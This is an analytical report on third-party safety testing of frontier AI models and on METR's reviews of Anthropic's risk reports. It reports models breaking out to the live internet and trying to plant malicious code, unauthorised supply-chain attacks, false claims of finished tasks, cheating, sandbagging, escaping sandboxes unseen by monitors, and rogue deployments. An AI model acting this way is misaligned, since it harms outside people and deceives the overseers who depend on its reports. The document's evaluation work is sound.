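Some of the most striking findings by outside testers concern models' tendency to break rules, which is neither a capability nor a failure of misuse safeguards.

UK AISI made one finding by accident, during a routine hacking evaluation between 25 and 28 July 2026 in which models had to break into simulated networks. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that UK AISI's security system detected data leaving the test environment through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then found that models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such events, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

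In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. In a technical paper quoted by Willison, UK AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. It leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. OpenAI writes that the task prompt had named the networks the models were allowed to attack, and that UK AISI informed the company on 3 August.

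UK AISI had therefore discovered that the models would go this far, but only because its own containment had failed. It later tightened the security of its test environments and published an analysis of Mythos 5's behavior. It is less clear whether the discovery told the developers anything new. On 30 July, two days after UK AISI detected the problem, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents from its own tests.

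In September, UK AISI and OpenAI reached conclusions about GPT-6 Astra that are hard to reconcile. OpenAI described the model as better aligned than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation based on tasks OpenAI staff had given to coding agents, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. These are rates of about 6 and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks.

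UK AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target depends on. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model still exceeded the task's limits in a minority of cases when those limits were stated explicitly.

Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in everyday coding and worse in a rare situation where it has an incentive to attack someone. The second finding is an important exception to "better aligned" for a reader deciding whether to give Astra wide access. OpenAI has not announced a decision in response. It had already revised the system card on 9 September to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

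Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 was broadly consistent with OpenAI's own findings. The model falsely stated that it had completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo otherwise found low rates of deception and no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding work suggested that the model was slightly more misaligned in most categories, but not severely misaligned in any.

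### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and they published the results together on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

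A competitor testing another developer's models knows how such models fail and has a motive to find faults, but it may also be lenient because the other developer is testing its models at the same time.

Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than expected to go along with clearly harmful requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) includes o4-mini in this group, names o3 as the most robust model, and reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* instead groups o4-mini with o3 and describes both as broadly in line with Anthropic's own models. The accounts of o4-mini may differ because Techzine's concerns misuse and Engadget's concerns the results as a whole.

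In its half of the exchange, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had identified generally matched its existing research priorities, so the findings mostly confirmed those priorities. OpenAI also pointed to improvements in GPT-5. It had launched that model in early August, only about a month after the tests ended, so the exchange probably had little influence on its training.

OpenAI's tests of the Claude models show how an outside evaluator can make mistakes. The Claude models were about as good as o3, or slightly better, at following their original instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, but in one scenario they were level with o3 once OpenAI accounted for errors by its automated grader. OpenAI had also developed some of its attacks by probing its own models, so those attacks could have missed weaknesses in Claude.

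The exchange was a useful precedent, but it can't settle whether outsiders find what developers miss. The models were already public, so no release depended on the results. The companies examined how the models tended to behave rather than their most dangerous capabilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the science of such evaluations is far from mature.

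### The cases compared

"New finding" in the table means that the outsider reported something the developer had not published. In most cases, readers can't tell whether the developer already knew about it.

| Result | Model | Outsider, access and time | Developer's finding | Outsider's finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI; early access, then the released product; length not published | None published on these flaws | Two security flaws; combined attack worked about half the time | Fixed within one business day |
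| New finding | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | UK AISI; prototypes, fewer guardrails, monitors' reasoning; about three months | Other internal and outside testing, including campaigns of over 5,000 hours | More than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | Safeguards substantially strengthened |
| New finding | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | FAR.AI; access not published; 40 hours | None published on these flaws | Three partial vulnerabilities; too much reliance on monitoring | OpenAI redesigned parts of the product after red-teaming as a whole |
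| New finding | GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards, April 2026 | UK AISI; pre-release safeguards; six hours to develop the attack | Final version blocked serious jailbreaks from other outside campaigns | Universal jailbreak | Several changes; final version unverified by UK AISI |
| New finding | GPT-6 Astra, biology, 2026 | SecureBio; versions with and without refusals; length not published | High; below thresholds for Critical | Clear gains in agent work; knowledge scores mixed | Rating unchanged |
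| New finding | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK AISI; hacking tasks over four days | None published for this test | 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet | UK AISI tightened its own security and informed OpenAI |
| Confirmation | GPT-5.5, hacking ability, April 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI with reduced refusals; Irregular; length not published | High; below Critical | Stronger than earlier GPT models | None |
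| Confirmation | GPT-5.5, biology, April 2026 | SecureBio with filters off, eight days; CAISI with reduced refusals | High | Above experts on knowledge; no broad increase since GPT-5 | None |
| Confirmation | GPT-5.5, deception, April 2026 | Apollo Research; near-final version; length not published | Slightly more misaligned, not severely | More false statements on one task; no substantially higher risk | None |
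| Confirmation | OpenAI and Claude models, summer 2025 | Each other's developer; some safeguards relaxed; about a month | Weaknesses mostly matched OpenAI's research priorities | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too permissive; Claude weaker on some jailbreaks | No release at stake |
| Disagreement | GPT-6 Astra, rule-breaking, September 2026 | UK AISI; simulations; length not published | About half as many serious flags as Sol | More unauthorised supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models | None announced |
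| Outside miss | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI; an earlier version; length not published | Thousands of unknown vulnerabilities found | Did not complete both simulated networks | UK AISI raised its results after testing a newer version |

Four of the six new findings concern safeguards, perhaps because it is easier to show that a safeguard is flawed than that a capability is dangerous. An attacker who gets past a safeguard once has proved that it can fail, and the developer can see exactly what to repair. After a capability test, someone still has to judge whether a score of 83% instead of 69% makes the model dangerous enough to treat differently.

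The repairs are also easy compared with the alternatives. CAISI found flaws that OpenAI could fix in a day, whereas rating a model as "Critical" would require much heavier security and perhaps delay the release. The table therefore can't show whether a developer would accept an outside finding that was very burdensome to act on.

### How common outside testing is

The Future of Life Institute's survey for its Summer 2026 index asked nine companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said yes, Z.ai said no, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. The number of companies that commissioned such tests could therefore be anywhere from four to eight.

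The question defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company, and some of these tests don't meet that definition. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators, though it says payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, which leaves out Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio.

Companies that answer "yes" can also mean very different amounts of testing. Anthropic named only UK AISI's cyber tests and referred readers to its published documents for the rest. Meta named eight organisations, whose tests covered jailbreaks, deception, cybersecurity and biology. Two companies reported their longest period of access, and both chose "more than two weeks" over the next option, "more than three weeks". Their longest access was therefore between 10 and 15 business days, fewer than the 20 in the EU Code.

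An outside evaluator may decline to test a model even when the developer offers access. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate the model directly, because it lacked capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment of AI research and loss of control.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test it without the developer's permission. UK AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in this way and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. However, such tests come too late to influence the release.

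### Which results the public sees

Eleven of the twelve rows in the table involve an OpenAI model. OpenAI publishes more detail about outside tests, so this count doesn't show that its models are worse than others. Google DeepMind told the institute that it publishes high-level summaries and has the final say on what they contain. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but readers can't add their work to a table like this one without the detailed results.

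Evaluators also need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release, though they may publish freely about a released model if they test it separately. OpenAI decides what goes into its system cards, but it shows evaluators its summaries so that they can check the facts. Anthropic's evaluators may publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts the text. Some evaluators, including CAISI and UK AISI, sometimes prefer to keep their results private.

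Companies' choices about which test results to publish could distort the record in either direction. Suppose outsiders run 100 tests and find something serious in 10 of them, a rate of 10%. If companies publish all 10 of those tests but only 18 of the other 90, the published rate will be 10 out of 28, or 36%. If they publish only 2 of the 10 and all of the other 90, it will be 2 out of 92, or about 2%.

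The published record of outside tests probably overrepresents flaws that were fixed, and underrepresents unfixed flaws and uneventful tests. A company has good reason to hide a flaw it can't fix, but much less reason to hide one it has already fixed, because the fix suggests that its process works. Evaluators build their reputations on striking discoveries, and journalists are unlikely to report that a test found nothing new. It isn't obvious which of these distortions is stronger.

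Government decisions may also rest on unpublished tests. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model days after its release. The institute's account attributes the order to national security concerns and mentions no test result. If an outside test did lead to the order, the table is missing the most consequential test so far.

A developer could make the record much easier to interpret by listing every outside test in the system card, with the evaluator, model version, dates and whether the developer has withheld any results. It could also publish the list of planned tests before the first one begins, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Readers could then tell a test that found nothing from one that the developer did not report.

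## What outside reviews of risk reports have found

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In all five, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it became less satisfied with the evidence Anthropic gave for that rating. METR also assessed four companies together in early 2026. Few other outside reviews of this kind are public, so most of the public evidence about them comes from METR's work with Anthropic, which has been unusually willing to be reviewed.

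### The pilot report, October 2025

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, samples from its alignment tests and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing down deceptive reasoning. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed only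 one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist led to the review's most important discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR ran no tests of this claim, but it asked for details. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

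METR still disagreed with Anthropic on several points. It thought a model might hide a simple bad motive without having to reason about it in writing, so Opus 4's trouble with hiding complex plans was less reassuring than Anthropic suggested. The model might also recognise a test without saying so in writing, which would weaken the alignment tests. METR also noted that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data with the company's actual precautions in place.

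METR nonetheless found the evidence strong enough overall to support a low rating, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

For the next review, METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections.

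METR objected that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios and honeypots without analyzing how often Opus 4.6 recognized them, or how it behaved when it did. METR was therefore "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that these tests had missed, so they might have missed something worse. For example, METR's own measurements had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, and five in which Opus 4.5 did. This comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models.

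METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It also tested how well the model could hide its reasoning, but did not first train it to do this as well as possible, so the results could understate its ability.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report six days later. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version of its review. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as practically the only likely source of misalignment, although METR thought that earlier stages of training could also cause it. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

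However, METR kept both major objections in the second version. Anthropic could improve its explanations in six days, but new experiments on test recognition or hidden reasoning would probably have taken much longer.

METR recommends reading the first version of its review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. This is good advice because, although Anthropic's revisions improved the report, someone who sees only the revised version may overestimate how well the company can assess its models without help.

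Readers also can't follow all of METR's changes of mind. Anthropic wrote in the original report that Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, and dropped the issue after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Anthropic also told METR that its tests of whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered problems.

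### Automated research, May 2026

METR next reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which covered all its models. Anthropic had rated the risk as "very low", again relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees. It gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its research.

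The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with it:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.
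- Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but apparently didn't question the reassuring answers in the same way. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
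- In METR's earlier experiments, software developers had been poor judges of how AI affected their own work.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dangerously long before it can do that. Research could still become much faster if people only decided what to study and AI systems wrote all the code and ran and analysed every experiment.

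This review also has two versions. In the original, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees had never directly said that it fell short. In fact, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it removed the issue from the updated version. In both versions, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the "very low" rating.

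The miscount was small, but nobody could have found it by reading the published report. METR found it by asking what happened in the follow-up conversations.

### The August report, reviewed in October and November 2026

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as "low", but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

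The internal version of the August report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have known it. In the pilot, by contrast, METR had considered the redactions reasonable and had found that few of them mattered to its conclusions.

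Anthropic suggested changes to the review before publication. The reviewers made minor edits but did not change their conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, 67 days after the report and 97 days after the date the report covered. The public therefore had Anthropic's rating for more than two months before it had METR's criticism.

METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research, which it did as part of a larger study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

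*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR about how much AI had sped up research. The threshold appears to be a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

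The public statement was probably true, but it would fit a factor of 1.3 as well as one of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to be sure that 1.97 is below the threshold, so Anthropic should have told the public how close its estimate was to the threshold.

### Agreeing with a conclusion that the report doesn't establish

METR separately rates whether a report presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claims, and whether METR agrees with those claims. METR can therefore agree that a risk is low while finding that the report fails to show it.

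| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the risk | METR's view of the evidence | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low, not negligible | Agrees | Strong enough overall | Reviewed it before publication, by informal understanding only to prevent leaks |
| March 2026, sabotage | Very low, not negligible | Agrees | Several claims weak | Veto and redactions |
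| May 2026, automated research | Very low | Agrees | Inadequate | Veto and redactions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agrees, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | Veto and redactions |
| November 2026, automated research | Low | Agrees | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Redactions only, which METR could disclose |

In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

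A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference such evidence can make. Suppose a report leaves a 10% chance that a model can automate dangerous research. The public then uses the model for months and nobody reports that it has done so. If there is a 20% chance of such silence when the model has the ability, and a 100% chance when it doesn't, the remaining chance that it has the ability is:

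(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = about 2%

A reviewer could reasonably call 2% "low" and still object that the report had only established 10%.

This matters most for models that a company uses only internally. These models have no public record, so someone reviewing a report on one would have only the 10%. The weaknesses METR found in the reports on Opus 4.6 would therefore have been much more serious in a report on the unreleased Model 2.

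The argument from limited capabilities will also become weaker as models improve. It was one of METR's reasons for accepting the low rating in 2025 and the main one in October 2026. If the next models are much more capable, a reviewer who finds the same gaps in the evidence may no longer be able to accept the rating.

### What the reviews changed

Anthropic made many changes to its documents in response to METR. It corrected what it had written about training pressure in the pilot and clarified its argument about Opus 4.6, and it was expected to correct the survey result. In the limitations section of its August report, Anthropic also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR had pressed this point since the pilot, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for including it.

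No public evidence shows that a review has changed any of Anthropic's risk ratings. METR never asked for a different rating, so it is unclear how the company would respond if it did. Some of METR's recommendations would require much more than rewriting a report. In March, for example, it suggested that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%.

Preparing material for a reviewer can also reveal problems. The search that led Anthropic to disclose three break-ins in July 2026 had missed some tests with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missed tests in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and discovered a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet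 access, and found no other case as serious.

The fourth break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model in March, it wrote that it was more confident in the low rating because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The statement about public use was accurate, since the break-in happened during a test before the release, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in when they assessed the model. The absence of known incidents is therefore weak evidence unless the company has searched its records thoroughly, which Anthropic had not done at the time of the March review.

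A 2026 outside test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents found gaps, and OpenAI widened the system's coverage in response.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It covers 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing at the company. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

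METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. Like Delaney and colleagues, it sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

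METR assessed each company as a whole because a rogue deployment depends on which computers the agents can reach, how much of their work the company monitors, and whether anyone would notice unusual activity, as well as on each model's abilities. Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier sections, monitors its new model T-1 closely but lets an older model run on servers that nobody watches. An evaluator who tested only T-1 would miss this. Assessing the company also allows evaluators to work on a regular schedule, so models that the company never releases still receive scrutiny.

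The drawback is that the public learns little about any one company. METR tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety, so readers can't tell whether one of the four was much worse than the others. The private reports may address this, but only the companies received them.

METR had more control over this publication than over its reviews for Anthropic from the same period. The companies received a draft a week in advance but had no right to approve it. METR is frank about the other limits:

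- A company could leave without anyone knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.
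- It needs good relationships with the companies, which influenced the design of the project and how hard it objected to redactions.

The right to leave secretly is the most serious of these. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether others withdrew. If the companies with the worst problems were the most likely to leave, the published results would make the industry look safer than it is.

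### One reviewer, working by invitation

Critics can reasonably object that METR did most of this work and that the companies invited it. SE Gyges doubts METR's independence and argues that it has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. In all five reviews of Anthropic's reports, the reviewers agreed with the company's rating. This could be because the ratings were right or because METR was reluctant to say that Anthropic was wrong. One reader of the Frontier Risk Report aptly commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need the evaluation.

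METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a review that Anthropic had the right to veto, and Anthropic let METR publish it. METR could also tell the public that it was working on the March and May reviews, so people might have noticed if one never appeared. Companies that took part in the Frontier Risk Report could avoid even that attention by leaving secretly.

The terms of outside reviews have also improved. In May, METR wrote that it hoped to limit companies to redactions, and by November Anthropic had accepted this limit for METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. But the terms still vary between projects, so readers have to check them for each review. In September, for example, Anthropic could edit METR's short assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model, although METR (2026) wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

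These replies show that METR is willing to criticise an argument, but none of its reviews has found the risk unacceptably high, so it's unclear whether it would publish such a finding. METR may also share blind spots with Anthropic, since both have used many of the same concepts and kinds of test. A second reviewer with a different background, assessing the same confidential material independently, could help with both problems. If it disagreed with METR, readers would learn that the evidence was open to interpretation.

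The other major objection is that the public can't see the evidence that companies withhold. METR replies that it sees the material itself and tells readers whether the redactions matter. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, for example, it noted that Anthropic had labeled a redaction "intellectual property protection" although the passage contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. It also thought that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside.

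If METR confirms a simple fact, such as that a redacted passage describes how Anthropic trains its models, readers have little reason to doubt it. METR's confirmation is less useful for judgments, such as how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research, because experts could interpret the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged in November that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

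Others can also drop important qualifications when they report such a judgment. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarises this as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. Because the evidence is not public, other researchers cannot check whether the acceleration extends to less clearly defined work.

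## Why an outside test can miss a dangerous capability

An evaluator that finds no dangerous capability in a model may have missed one. Readers can often judge how likely that is from details such as the number of attempts and the version of the model tested.

| Cause | Signs in the report | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Refusals count as failures; no description of prompts, tools or computing limits | A version without refusals; prompts and tools adapted to the model; further training on similar tasks |
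| Too few attempts | "The model could not do this", with no number of attempts | More attempts; a stated upper bound; a record of how far each attempt got |
| Too little time | A "preliminary" assessment; days of access; results mostly from the developer | Earlier access; tests that are ready before the model arrives |
| Earlier version of the model | Words such as "snapshot" or "checkpoint"; test dates long before the release | Repeating the most important tests on the final version |
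| Test doesn't match the threat | Near-perfect scores; quizzes used to judge practical work | Harder tasks; a test for each step on the path to harm |
| Model suspects a test | No figure for evaluation awareness, or no estimate of its effect | Comparing obvious tests with realistic ones; further training; monitoring real use |

### Weak elicitation

Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how they affected outside tests of Anthropic's Fable 5. In Claude Code, another model, Opus 4.8, answered any task that a safeguard flagged, and testers could see the switch only in a separate log. Most testers used the API, where Fable 5 refused flagged tasks. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the task to Opus 4.8, but neither choice measured Fable 5's ability.

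Suppose an evaluator tests T-1, the model from the invented company Tarn AI in earlier sections, on 100 hacking tasks. T-1 refuses 30 and solves 49 of the other 70. Its score is 49% if refusals count as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 49% is a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer gets, but a thief with the model's weights could get closer to 70% by training the refusals away.

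In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI describes a test in which it told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even with its safeguards switched off. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, an evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have reported a success rate of about 16% (0.36 × 0.45) instead of 45%.

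Few recent studies measure how much a model's score rises with better elicitation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did so for one ability, telling tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower on a fixed set of questions than on questions chosen for each model. Questions that worked well on one model could work hardly better than chance on another, so an evaluator who reuses last year's questions may underestimate this year's model.

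Further training can make a bigger difference. In December 2025, UK AISI published an "auditing game" that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Better prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden ability either. Training the models on the task did, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. A jump in performance after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But performance after training is a better estimate of what the model can do, which is a good reason to let evaluators train the models they test.

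### Too few attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task. The chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 60 failures, the model's true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, though it may be zero. But an attacker can try many times. If the success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The table shows how high that chance could be.

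| Failures in the test | Upper bound on success rate | Attacker's chance in 10 attempts | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | up to 95% | up to more than 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | up to 39% | up to 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | up to 10% | up to 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1% | up to 10% |

If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding is always 95%. To lower that bound to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, or roughly 5,800 failures for an attacker who tries 100 times. Few evaluators could run that many attempts at a task that takes a model hours.

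A 5% success rate is more worrying for hacking than for biology, because a failed attempt sets a hacker back less. Someone attacking a network can run hundreds of attempts automatically and see at once whether one has worked, unless the model's developer notices and bans the account. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may lose weeks of laboratory work with each failure, and may not know why it failed.

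The formula also assumes the attempts are independent. If an evaluator runs six tasks ten times each, and all ten runs of a task fail for the same reason, the 60 failures provide little more evidence than six independent ones would. The upper bound is then about 39% instead of 5%.

If a test can't be solved, even thousands of failures are no evidence that a model lacks the capability. UK AISI once accidentally misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert. With a less persistent model, UK AISI might have recorded an ordinary failure. Evaluators can prevent this by having a person solve each task first. They should also record how far each attempt got, because 60 attempts that all stopped at the first of 32 steps are much more reassuring than 60 that reached the 31st.

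### Too little time

Testing takes longer as models and their safeguards improve. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers given only one hour would have found the older model's jailbreak but missed the newer one's, which a patient attacker could still find.

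Evaluators with little time also have to rely more on the developer. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, half the time the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It ran a few tests of its own, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If Anthropic's benchmarks had missed a capability, METR would probably have missed it too. METR disclosed these limits and called the assessment preliminary.

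Long tasks are the hardest to fit into a short evaluation. If a task takes an agent three days, an evaluator with ten days can run it only three times, and may spend two of those runs finding faults in the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behavior only after wider internal use had begun, because long-running work on a network was difficult to test in a short time. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. That would catch more of the concerning behavior, but some of the harm might happen before it is caught.

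### An earlier version of the model

METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day of the model's release. METR (2026) had made its observations by 23 September, 47 days earlier, on a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". The evaluation gives this date, but anyone who saw only the title would assume that METR had tested the released model.

The last weeks of training may make a model better at hacking, or they may mostly teach it to refuse. The evaluator can't know which without testing again, but it doesn't have to repeat every test. It could rerun the 20 tasks the snapshot came closest to solving, since a small improvement would show up there first. It should also rerun them if the developer gives the same model new tools.

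### Tests that don't match the threat

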